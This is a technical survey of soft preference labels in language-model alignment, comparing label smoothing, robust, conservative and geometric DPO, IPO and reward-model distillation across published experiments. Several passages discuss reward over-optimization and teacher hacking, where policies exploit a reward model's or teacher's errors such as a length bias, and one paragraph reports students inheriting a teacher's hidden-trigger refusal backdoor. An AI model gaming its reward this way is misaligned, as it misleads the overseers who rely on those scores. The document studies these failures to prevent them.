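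The ablation measures smoothing's separate effect only on recognition accuracy. Adding smoothing raised accuracy from 66.0% to 66.8% on an English dataset, and from 50.9% to 51.4% and from 64.4% to 72.8% on two Chinese ones. These gains may partly reflect the extra training data. In the listening test, 20 native speakers rated speech from the full method at 3.81 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.61 with the ordinary reward model, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the test did not include speech from a policy trained with smoothing alone.

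Smoothing may also work differently here than in a reward model trained on preference pairs. The reward is the negative of the classifier's smoothed loss, and the label gives 0.92 to the requested emotion and 0.02 to each of the others. Leaving aside the other two techniques, the reward is highest when the classifier is 92% sure of the requested emotion and falls if it becomes more certain, so the policy has no incentive to exaggerate beyond that point. A reward model trained on pairs has no such upper limit on the score of a new response.

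## Soft labels in direct preference optimization

In DPO a soft label acts on the policy directly, with no reward model in between. Training on one pair changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

−(dL/dh) · β · (∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters. The last bracket raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and it is the same for every loss in the table below. The losses differ only in the slope dL/dh, which sets the strength of the push and decides whether it ever stops. Here p is the label for the winner, ε is the assumed rate of labelling errors and c stands for ε/(1 − 2ε).

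| Method | Loss on one pair | Slope | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(h) | σ(h) − 1 | no limit |
| Conservative DPO | −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h) | σ(h) − p | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Robust DPO | −log σ(h) − c·h | σ(h) − 1 − c | no limit |
| IPO | (h − 0.5)² | 2h − 1 | 0.5 |
| Soft IPO | (h − (p − 0.5))² | 2h − (2p − 1) | p − 0.5 |
| Geometric DPO | −log σ((2p − 1)h) | −(2p − 1) · σ(−(2p − 1)h) | no limit if p > 0.5 |

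### Which losses stop

Conservative DPO uses ordinary cross-entropy with a soft label, and constant label smoothing is one case of it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits conservative DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell.

Chowdhury and his co-authors also assume that annotators record the wrong winner at a known rate ε, but their robust DPO uses this rate in the opposite way. Writing L(w, l) for the DPO loss with the recorded label and L(l, w) for the loss with the label reversed, they minimize

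[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label errors, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For a single label, it equals the hard-label loss minus c·h, whereas smoothing adds ε·h. With ε = 0.1, its slope is σ(h) − 1.125, so robust DPO sharpens the hard label, as if the winner had a label of 1.125 and the loser one of −0.125. Training on that label pushes the margin h up without limit, because the slope's magnitude always stays above 0.125.

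In robust DPO, only contradictory labels can keep the margin from growing without limit. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response a to response b and 10% of the labels are wrong. Response a then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and robust DPO correctly estimates the preference for a at 80%. But if a wins at least 90% of the recorded comparisons at the same error rate, the margin has no finite target. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the preferred response wins 100% of its recorded comparisons.

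Identity preference optimization (IPO), the finite-margin alternative to DPO, uses a squared error. In the notation used here, its target margin is 0.5, the same as conservative DPO's with a label of 0.62. Soft labels lower IPO's target to 0.4 for a label of 0.9 and to 0.1 for a label of 0.6, compared with 2.20 and 0.41 in conservative DPO. With β = 0.1, reaching IPO's target of 0.5 changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of 148, compared with 3.5 billion for conservative DPO with a label of 0.9. The squared error corrects a margin that is too wide as strongly as one that is too narrow. Papers scale IPO's target differently, so their values of β aren't directly comparable.

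*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* introduces geometric DPO, which replaces each response's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. For a label p of 0.7, π(w) becomes π(w)^0.7 · π(l)^0.3, and π(l) becomes π(w)^0.3 · π(l)^0.7. The result is the DPO loss with the margin multiplied by 2p − 1, which is 0.4 here. A pair with a label of 0.5 has no effect, whereas conservative DPO would hold its margin at zero.

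At a margin of zero, the geometric and conservative DPO losses have the same slope, 0.5 − p, where p is the soft label. With a label of 0.7, conservative DPO raises the margin more slowly as it grows and stops at 0.85. Geometric DPO keeps raising the margin at every finite value, for any label above 0.5. It gives uncertain pairs less weight early in training, but it doesn't cap their margins.

Later in training the weighting reverses. At a margin of 5, a label of 0.7 gives a slope of −0.048 and a hard label gives −0.007, because the softer label multiplies the margin by 0.4, which gives 2, and the loss is still fairly steep there. If gradient descent acted directly on the margins, both pairs would reach a margin of 3 at about the same time, and after that the doubtful pair would have the larger margin. A short run may well end before this happens. The paper's appendix has a proof that geometric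 DPO gets closer to the optimal policy than DPO does, but the proof assumes that geometric DPO's margins are 2p − 1 times DPO's. This assumption is about right at the start of training and wrong later.

If every label has the same value p, geometric DPO is identical to DPO with β multiplied by 2p − 1. When p = 0.7, for example, geometric DPO with β = 0.3 is equivalent to DPO with β = 0.12. "Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels" therefore recommends a larger β for geometric DPO.

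### Tests with wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens and used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed and flipped 40% of the labels. They also applied the smoothed and robust losses to a separate reward model, which they used for PPO. The table gives the average true reward of the finished policies.

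| Training method | Clean hard labels | Flipped, hard loss | Flipped, smoothed loss | Flipped, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing helped the policy that had a separate reward model and hurt the one without. The harm could come from softening the preferences twice. The flipped labels lower a certain preference to 0.6, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 lowers it again to 0.52, a log-odds margin of only 0.08. With β = 0.1, training could then change the odds between the two reviews by a factor of 2.2, compared with 58 without smoothing. PPO may be less sensitive to this, since it can keep increasing a flattened reward as long as the KL penalty is weak.

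The task also favours policies that move far from the reference policy. The classifier that supplied the clean labels is the true reward, so a policy is unlikely to lose reward by making its reviews more and more positive, and soft labels have little over-optimization to prevent.

The researchers ran a second test on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding errors. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, conservative DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 39.2%, DPO by 45.8% and robust DPO by 51.2%. They chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO, and used the same value for conservative DPO. The three methods in effect give the winner labels of 0.9, 1 and 1.125, and the results rise in the same order. We would expect this order if all three policies were still short of the peak in true quality, because the loss that pushed hardest would then do best. Without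 the KL divergence of each policy, we can't tell whether that explains the results or whether robust DPO really corrected labelling errors.

Robust DPO removes the bias but needs more data, about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, according to the paper's error bound. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The bound assumes that the reference policy's responses cover the relevant features well.

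### Six datasets with graded labels

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tests soft labels that differ between pairs. The policies were copies of Google's small language model PaLM 2-XS, and the larger PaLM 2-L supplied the labels. The researchers showed PaLM 2-L two responses, compared its probabilities for the answers "(1)" and "(2)", and averaged the results over both orders of the responses. They rounded the same probabilities to get the hard labels for DPO, so both kinds of label reflect the same preferences.

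PaLM 2-L gave most pairs of Reddit summaries, and most pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, a label close to 0.5 or 1. To get more intermediate labels, the researchers paired the preferred responses in these standard datasets with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They did the same with human-written plans from Plasma Plan, a collection of everyday goals such as seeing a film. Two further versions of Plasma Plan had less certain labels. "Skewed" left out labels of 0.8 and above, and "Stairs" had labels between 0.65 and 0.9, with the lower ones most common.

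PaLM 2-L also judged the finished policies. The table shows how often (%) it preferred their responses to GPT-4's.

| Dataset | Before tuning | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 5.7 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 31.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Plasma Plan | 24.5 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 24.5 | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |
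| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 24.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 |

Geometric DPO did best on all six datasets. Conservative DPO did worse than DPO with hard labels, by as much as 30 points on Plasma Plan. The methods ranked in the same order on the three Plasma Plan datasets when the researchers replaced PaLM 2-XS with the open models Gemma 2B and 7B.

The 30-point gap is smaller by other measures. A response counts as a win even if the judge gives it a probability of only 0.51. The judge's average probabilities on Plasma Plan were 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for conservative DPO and 55.9% for geometric DPO, so many contests must have been close. The win rates were 83.2%, 76.0% and 85.5% against plans by PaLM 2-L instead of GPT-4.

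The differences also depended on the specially built pairs. With the original pairs from the Reddit and Anthropic datasets, geometric DPO beat DPO by less than one point on the two Anthropic datasets and lost by 0.3 points on the summaries, again measured against GPT-4. Conservative DPO did slightly better than DPO on harmlessness. The researchers also trained one policy on the helpful and harmless data together, whose preferences often conflict. DPO's win rates against PaLM 2-L were then 71.6% for helpfulness and 70.3% for harmlessness, compared with 72.7% and 72.4% for conservative DPO and 74.1% and 73.7% for geometric DPO.

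Geometric DPO's lead over DPO doesn't seem to come from tolerating wrong labels better. Flipping 30% of the labels in Plasma Plan lowered geometric DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L by 4.4 points and DPO's by 3.6.

### Predicting preferences and writing good responses

The researchers also checked how well each policy's implicit reward predicted PaLM 2-L's preferences between plans. All three methods did well on pairs of human and PaLM 2-L plans, like those in the training data, and DPO got 94.0% right. DPO's accuracy fell to 61.6% when GPT-4 plans replaced the human ones, and to 66.3% with GPT-3.5 plans. Geometric DPO's accuracy fell less, and conservative DPO had the best average accuracy even though it had produced the worst plans.

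The paper explains this as a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text, and illustrates it with a choice among 100 actions. The reward rises steadily from one end of the scale to the other, and the training data has two peaks, around actions 20 and 70. The researchers labelled pairs of actions with Bradley–Terry probabilities, trained a reward with each of the three losses, and computed the resulting policy by multiplying the data distribution by exp(r). Conservative DPO learned the preferences accurately, but its policy still had its highest peak in the low-reward region because so much of the data was there, so a system that always outputs the most probable action would choose a poor one. DPO and geometric DPO moved the peak to the high-reward region.

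This example shows the effect of the KL penalty's strength. Suppose action 70 has a reward 1 higher than action 20, but the starting policy chooses action 20 five times as often. With the correct reward and β = 1, the optimal policy still chooses action 20 about 1.8 times as often as action 70. If a loss exaggerates the reward difference to 2, action 70 becomes the more likely choice. Halving β would have the same effect without distorting the reward. Conservative DPO found the optimal policy for β = 1, and a smaller β would have allowed the policy to move further from the starting one.

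The main experiments may also have used too large a β for conservative DPO. On Plasma Plan, the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO and geometric DPO and used the best for each, which was 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for geometric DPO. They also used 0.1 for conservative DPO, but the paper reports no search for that method. Conservative DPO presumably needs a smaller β than DPO because its margins stop growing, and DPO itself did best at the lowest value tried.

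A more serious problem is that PaLM 2-L supplied the training labels, judged the results, and helped select which checkpoint of each policy to test. If a policy learned to exploit a quirk in PaLM 2-L's judgments, the evaluation would count that as an improvement. The researchers compared PaLM 2-L with human judges on 861 pairs of plans, and the two agreed on 81.3%. That is reassuring about ordinary plans, but policies trained on PaLM 2-L's labels may well produce more of the plans on which PaLM 2-L and human judges disagree.

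The judge may favor longer plans, since its instructions call for complete and informative ones, and the win rates don't correct for length. In the paper's sample plans for gathering dirty laundry, conservative DPO produces 3 steps, DPO 6 and geometric DPO 7. For accepting an online survey task, the counts are 6, 8 and 11. Two examples can't establish a pattern. Each result also comes from a single training run.

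The paper's claim that geometric DPO reduces over-optimization is based on how fast the margins grew during training. The margins grew fastest in DPO, more slowly in geometric DPO, and slowest in conservative DPO. By that measure, conservative DPO over-optimized least, but its policies were the worst on Plasma Plan. A small margin can mean either that a policy avoided over-optimization or that it barely improved.

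### Over-optimization curves for direct methods

Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of over-optimization in direct methods, plotted win rate against KL divergence for the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. They didn't include soft labels, but their version of IPO has a target margin of 1, the same margin at which conservative DPO would stop with a label of 0.73. Their study is therefore the closest available test of whether a finite target helps.

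IPO was less prone to over-optimization than the other two losses, and showed little or none with the largest model (6.9 billion parameters). However, it also ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β, so its finite target clearly kept the policy closer to the reference. This doesn't establish that IPO's summaries were better at the same KL divergence. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described the direct methods' win rates well, but a parabola like the one for best-of-n fitted about equally well.

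The weakest models relied most heavily on length. The length of a response alone explained its implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Adding a length penalty changed the curves but didn't remove the over-optimization.

A preference label doesn't control the probability of responses missing from the data, which is part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues show that this holds even when a pair has two contradictory labels, which is equivalent to a single label of 0.5. A policy can then minimize the loss by always choosing a response that nobody has rated. In a small simulation with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, even though IPO has a finite target.

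Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace over-optimization to how DPO limits the policy's movement. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that pushes the margin up and a squared term that holds it near zero. The squared term behaves like a KL penalty only while the policy's responses resemble the training pairs. Later, it can push probability towards responses outside the data.

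Extending their expansion to soft labels shows that the two soft losses change the relative strength of the squared term's restraint in opposite directions. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 weakens the pushing term by 20% and leaves the squared term unchanged, so the restraint becomes relatively stronger. Geometric DPO with a label of 0.7 reduces the pushing term to 40% of its original size and the squared term to 16%, so the restraint becomes relatively weaker. In both cases, the restraint still applies only to the training pairs.

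In their experiments, a gold reward model labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and later judged the results, a design similar to that of Gao and colleagues. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), DPO's win rate peaked after 30 to 40% of the training data and then fell. A method with an additional, stronger penalty on divergence prevented this decline, but penalizing length or adding a term that keeps the preferred responses probable didn't.

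Nguyen and colleagues also prevented it, by weighting each pair by how probable its two responses are under the current policy relative to the reference. As the policy moves away from the training pairs, their weights shrink, and training almost stops at a KL divergence of about 30 nats. They didn't test conservative, robust or geometric DPO in this way, but their design would suit such a test well because it includes a known true reward, several values of β and repeated runs.

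### Weighting pairs by confidence

Recent work has mostly followed geometric DPO in using confidence as a weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model on a portion of the human labels and let it label the remaining pairs. They then multiply the DPO loss on each pair by 2p − 1, where p is the small model's confidence in its choice. This is the same factor as in geometric DPO, but it stands outside the logarithm, so the slope is

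−(2p − 1)(1 − σ(h))

A doubtful pair therefore never gets a stronger push than a clear one at the same margin, and the late reversal in geometric DPO can't happen. The margins still have no finite target, so they all keep growing if training continues.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers kept only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident. Policies trained on these pairs did better than policies trained on the full set, whether the small model or humans had labeled it. Policies trained with the weighted loss and human labels for only 20% of the data also beat DPO trained on all the human labels. Each policy was scored by how often a separate reward model preferred its response to the starting model's, and each setting was run only once. This score doesn't measure how far the policies moved from the starting model, so the weighting could have helped by correcting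 the mix of pairs or by changing the amount of optimization.

This method needs an annotator that is right more often when it is more confident, but its probabilities don't have to be calibrated. Afzali and colleagues trained their annotator on hard labels. If label smoothing makes confidence worse at separating correct predictions from errors in preference models, as it does in image classifiers, training the annotator on smoothed labels would give more of the largest weights to its mistakes.

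*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a separate amount γ from each pair's margin h before computing the loss, which becomes −log σ(h − γ). γ is lower for pairs that are ambiguous under the policy and higher for clear ones. The paper describes this as adaptive label smoothing, with a larger ε for ambiguous pairs, but its derivation equates the values of the two losses, while training depends on their gradients.

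Comparing the slopes only partly supports their interpretation. At a margin of 0.5, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 weakens the push by 0.12, as smoothing with ε = 0.12 would, but the equivalent ε shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The loss therefore slows the growth of ambiguous pairs' margins for a while, though unlike real smoothing it never stops it.

Sun and co-authors added their method to SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, and tested it on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.1 to 1.9 points for three of the models and by 5.7 points for the fourth, Qwen 2.5.

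Sun and colleagues also report results for a method they call robust DPO, which scored within two points of DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons and 10.9 points higher in the other. But the formula they give for it is the one for conservative DPO. The two losses move the label in opposite directions, so these results can't be used as evidence for either until we know which one they ran.

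## Targets supplied by a teacher or a reward model

A developer can get a different soft label for each pair, without several raters or an AI judge, by training a reward model on ordinary hard labels. The reward model gives every pair a probability based on what it learned from similar pairs. The policy can then learn from these probabilities, or from the reward model's margins, by supervised training without reinforcement learning. It isn't obvious that this should help, because the reward model is trained on the same labels the policy could learn from directly. It can't add information about what people want, and it makes its own errors.

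### Less noise, plus the teacher's errors

A hard label is a single draw from the range of opinions about a pair. If a share p of raters prefers response a to response b, one rater will pick a with probability p and b otherwise. For a model with a margin of h on this pair, the two possible labels give losses that differ by exactly h, so the loss varies from one draw to the next with a variance of

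p(1 − p)h²

With p = 0.7 and h = 2, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.92 around an average of only 0.73. A label equal to p gives the average every time, which removes this source of noise.

In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) proved the general result for classifiers. They call a teacher that knows the true probabilities a Bayes teacher. Its labels give the same expected loss as hard labels, with lower variance unless the label is certain or the student's loss is the same for every plausible label. In a simulation with two overlapping groups of points, students of a Bayes teacher were clearly more accurate than students trained on hard labels when there were few examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added.

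A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the student's training loss and its true loss by two terms:

(variance of the loss under the teacher's labels) / N + constant × (average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²

The first term shrinks as the number of examples N grows, but the second doesn't. With 1,000 pairs like the one above, hard labels leave a typical error of 0.03 in the average loss. A teacher that overestimates p by 0.05 on every pair shifts the average loss by 0.10 regardless of N, so with more than 84 pairs its bias outweighs the noise it removes. Errors that vary in sign from pair to pair mostly cancel, but a teacher that overrates long answers makes errors that don't, and a policy can exploit them.

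Label smoothing also reduces variance by accepting some bias, but more crudely. On a preference pair, it multiplies the variance of the loss by (1 − 2ε)², or 0.64 at ε = 0.1, and it biases every target towards 0.5.

The bound depends on the quality of the teacher's probabilities, and a more accurate teacher can have worse ones. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the 14-layer teacher had the best probabilities and produced the best student. This may be another reason smoothed networks, though more accurate, have sometimes made poor teachers. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) extends the argument to the noise in individual training steps, and recommends Bayesian neural networks as teachers because their probabilities are better calibrated.

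Reward models trained on hard labels can be badly overconfident. Temperature scaling, a simple correction, has made classifiers better teachers. When Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer network into a 14-layer one, the teacher's probabilities were best at a temperature of 2, and the student did best with the teacher at 3. But temperature scaling a reward model divides all its margins by a constant. For a policy that learns to match those margins, this has the same effect as raising β, so a developer who already tunes β gains nothing from it.

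The theory also assumes that teacher and student learn from different examples, whereas preference tuning usually reuses the same pairs for both. A reward model that has memorized a pair returns its hard label. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the pairs in half, training a reward model on each half, and labeling each half with the model trained on the other. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that combined cross-fitting with a change to the loss that corrects for the teacher's bias.

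### Teacher hacking

A soft target is only an estimate, so a student can fit it too closely. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training in which the student keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth the teacher approximates. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the student also gets closer to the teacher on prompts it never trained on.

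Their experiment resembles the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, served as the oracle, which stood in for the truth. The teacher and student were smaller T5 models, with 800 million and 250 million parameters. The researchers first trained both on a limited set of the oracle's answers. The teacher then summarized 200,000 news articles, and the student trained for 50 epochs to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the summaries. The researchers tracked the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle on held-out articles.

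With this fixed set of summaries, the distance to the teacher kept falling, while the distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. The same happened in translation and instruction following, and with two other measures of divergence. But when the 800-million-parameter teacher was paired with a student of only 77 million parameters, the distance to the teacher also rose slightly, which suggests ordinary overfitting.

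Teacher hacking didn't occur when either the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for each batch. Both distances fell throughout, and the student ended about 17 nats from the oracle, whereas the student trained on fixed summaries never got much below 19. When the student's own new summaries were used in 10% of batches, the distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% teacher hacking disappeared. Stopping after one to three epochs also prevented it.

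The variety of articles also mattered. When the same number of summaries came from a fifth as many articles, with five summaries of each, the student got about as close to the teacher as before but ended further from the oracle. Reducing the variety had almost no effect in translation, where the sentences were short.

With fresh text, the distance to the teacher fell as a power of training time, which appears as a straight line on a log-log plot, but with fixed text it departed from that line at about the time hacking began. Developers can measure this distance without an oracle, so the departure could help them detect hacking.

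Fresh responses have the opposite effect in reward over-optimization, where the policy keeps producing new responses and finds the ones the reward model overrates. The effect differs because the objectives differ. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly on every input ends up exactly as wrong as the teacher, whereas only the KL penalty limits how far a policy goes in maximizing its reward. Tiapkin and colleagues also worked with token probabilities, while a preference label gives only one number per pair, so their results suggest a risk for soft preference labels but don't measure its size.

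Detailed targets can also pass on unwanted behaviour. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing a hidden trigger. Students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities refused up to 85.5% of such requests, while students trained on text the teachers had written refused at most 3%.

### Matching a reward model's margins

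The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose for DPO's infinite margins makes a reward model the teacher and the policy the student. For a pair of responses a and b, the policy minimizes

(r(a) − r(b) − h)²

where r is the reward model's score and h is the policy's own margin. The human label doesn't appear in this loss, so the pairs can be unlabelled. The reward model scores them once, before training starts, and it can be much larger than the policy.

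Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every response the policy could give, the policy that minimizes this loss is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, so supervised training has the same optimum as reinforcement learning. But that optimum includes the reward model's mistakes, so distillation fixes the infinite margins but not over-optimization. Real pairs also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss leaves the probabilities of the rest undetermined.

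The reward model also learned from hard labels, so its own targets were infinite, and the targets it supplies are finite only because it did not reach them. In the main experiment, the reward models trained for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, about six passes over the data. Longer training might well have produced harder targets.

Reward margins have one advantage over a constant target: they add up. IPO, the squared-error method with a fixed target margin, in effect gives every winner a reward of 1 and every loser 0. Suppose a beats b and b beats c. With a target of 0.5, IPO fits both pairs exactly and separates a from c by 1. If the data also record that a beats c, the third target of 0.5 conflicts with the other two and the separation falls to 0.67, so consistent evidence that a is better than c weakens the policy's preference for a. A reward model's targets can't conflict in this way, because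 its margin between a and c is always the sum of its margins between a and b and between b and c.

### Pessimism about the reward

One reward model may be wrong in a way that several different ones are not. Fisch and colleagues therefore also train against a set of reward models r₁ to r_k, and look for the policy that does best according to whichever model rates it lowest:

max over π of min over i of { E_π[r_i] − E_π₀[r_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

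Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. A large improvement in one model's score does not count if another model's score does not improve.

This objective can be turned into a loss because its solution is the policy closest to the reference policy, as measured by KL(π₀ ‖ π), among those that are optimal for a single reward model in the set. The derivation requires the set to include every weighted average of its models. Suppose one model scores a above b by 1, the other scores b above a by 1, and the reference policy is evenly split. The cautious choice is to stay evenly split, which is optimal for the average of the two models but not for either model alone.

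The training loss is a relaxed version:

min over i of (squared margin loss for r_i) + γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The minimum selects the reward model that the policy already fits best. The caution comes from the second term, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which reverses the direction of the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀). Suppose the reference policy π₀ gives a response 20% of the time, and the trained policy π lowers that probability to one in ten billion and scales up all the others equally. The usual penalty is only 0.22 nats, because it weights each response by its probability under π, where the lost response barely counts. The second term weights each response by its probability under π₀ and is 4.1 nats, so it is much better at stopping the policy from abandoning good responses.

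Fisch and colleagues also add this penalty to plain DPO, without a reward model. They show that for a single pair, with the penalty computed on its two responses and the winner's probability held fixed, the margin stops at a finite value. Label smoothing with ε = γ/β would stop it at the same value, so β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 correspond to ε = 0.1. Unlike smoothing, the penalty also pushes up the probability of both responses. In their training runs, it reduced the fall in the probability of the preferred summaries but didn't eliminate it.

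### Summaries with a length bias

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and relabelled every pair with it. The longer summary, defined as one with at least 10% more tokens, won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. Every label in these sets agreed with the oracle, and only the choice of pairs was misleading. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2-XS, and each policy's score was the average reward the oracle gave its summaries.

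The experiment compared DPO and IPO with four alternatives. Distilled DPO matches one reward model's margins, and pessimistic DPO adds the reversed KL penalty to the ordinary DPO loss. The other two combine distillation with pessimism; one uses a single reward model and the other uses five.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three methods with distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won 70% or 80% of the time, plain distillation with one reward model did best, again significantly better than DPO and IPO. The researchers report no significant advantage at 60%, the setting closest to the undistorted data.

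Pessimism without distillation performed worse than the methods that used distillation, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reward model's margins. Distillation probably didn't help just by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy, because DPO with a larger β should then have done equally well. The researchers chose the best of seven values of β, from 0.01 to 100, for each DPO variant and each training set, and tuned IPO in the same way. They don't plot reward against KL divergence, which would have been a more direct check.

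The gain from using five reward models is weak evidence about pessimism in general, because the researchers built the set knowing what was wrong with the data. They trained the five models on subsets in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, so some of the models always lacked the bias of the full training set. When the training set favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched models trained to favour long ones. Using checkpoints from one reward model's training run as the set requires no such knowledge, but it gave no improvement.

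The benefit of distillation nearly vanished on data without an artificial bias. The researchers trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, leaving out IPO, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge the responses. DPO beat the starting model in 64.2% of comparisons, distilled DPO in 65.6% and the version with five reward models in 65.8%. Compared directly with DPO, distilled DPO won 48.2% and lost 48.2%, and the version with five models won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

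### Mixing hard labels with a preference model's probabilities

A teacher's probabilities don't have to replace the recorded labels entirely. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a method called DP3O, which trains a reward model on the hard-labelled pairs and then uses cross-entropy to fit the policy to the mixed label

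λ + (1 − λ)q

where q is the reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better and λ is the weight of the hard label. If the reward model disagrees with a label and q is 0.2, λ = 0.5 gives the recorded winner a target of 0.6. With λ = 0, the target would be 0.2 and would reverse the preference. At λ = 0.5 or above, the teacher can weaken a label but never reverse it. In the researchers' error bound, which follows the one by Menon and colleagues, the term for the teacher's errors is multiplied by 1 − λ.

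The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data and treated the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the truth. The policy and the teacher were both 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models. Each score in the table is the average of two win rates (%), one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. The last two columns show results after the researchers flipped a share of the labels. Iterative DPO takes more compute than the other methods. In each of three rounds, the policy writes eight new responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair.

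| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| Robust DPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| Distilled DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Constant smoothing, in conservative DPO, lowered the win rate by 8.6 points when no errors were added, and the teacher's probabilities raised it by 4.7. Both kinds of label shrink the target margins, so smaller margins alone probably don't explain DP3O's gain. The variation in labels between pairs seems to matter. Using β = 0.05 for every policy made the comparison less fair to the other methods, and conservative DPO in particular might have done better with a smaller value. However, the researchers chose conservative DPO's smoothing strength, ε = 0.3, to match the share of labels that contradicted the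 gold ranking before they flipped any.

When 45% of labels were flipped, iterative DPO ended far below the starting model because it turned the predictions of a nearly uninformative reward model into hard labels. It also chose the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, which selects for the reward model's errors. DP3O used a reward model trained on the same noisy labels and did slightly better than DPO.

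In the ablation, every mixture that gave the teacher some weight beat hard labels alone. Zhang and colleagues also argue for keeping some of the hard label to protect against an unreliable teacher. The best λ therefore depends on how good the teacher is, and the best value for this dataset may not suit another. They suggest choosing λ for each pair, with less weight on the teacher where it is unreliable, but haven't tested this.

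The kind of teacher also mattered. The policy was worse when a DPO policy's implicit reward supplied the probabilities than when a separate reward model did. A further experiment with randomly assigned training labels suggests why. The researchers trained both kinds of model for three epochs from the same 1.4-billion-parameter starting point. DPO memorized the random labels almost perfectly, while the reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing.

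This supports the view that a separate reward model protects training from infinite margins because it does not reach its own targets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the reward model and 103 million in the policy. But the layers below can presumably memorize labels too, so longer training might have removed the protection.

They also tested teachers of different quality, training only on the teacher's probabilities (λ = 0) and treating another language model's judgements as the truth. A reward model predicted 82.4% of preferences correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.24, and the policy it taught beat the starting model 77.1% of the time. The corresponding figures were 68.3%, 0.32 and 74.8% for a language model trained as a judge, and 52.2%, 0.46 and 70.4% for one merely prompted to judge. The order fits the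 theory, but accuracy and calibration improved together, so the test can't show which matters. Even a teacher barely better than chance produced a policy with a 70% win rate, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with the quality of the labels.

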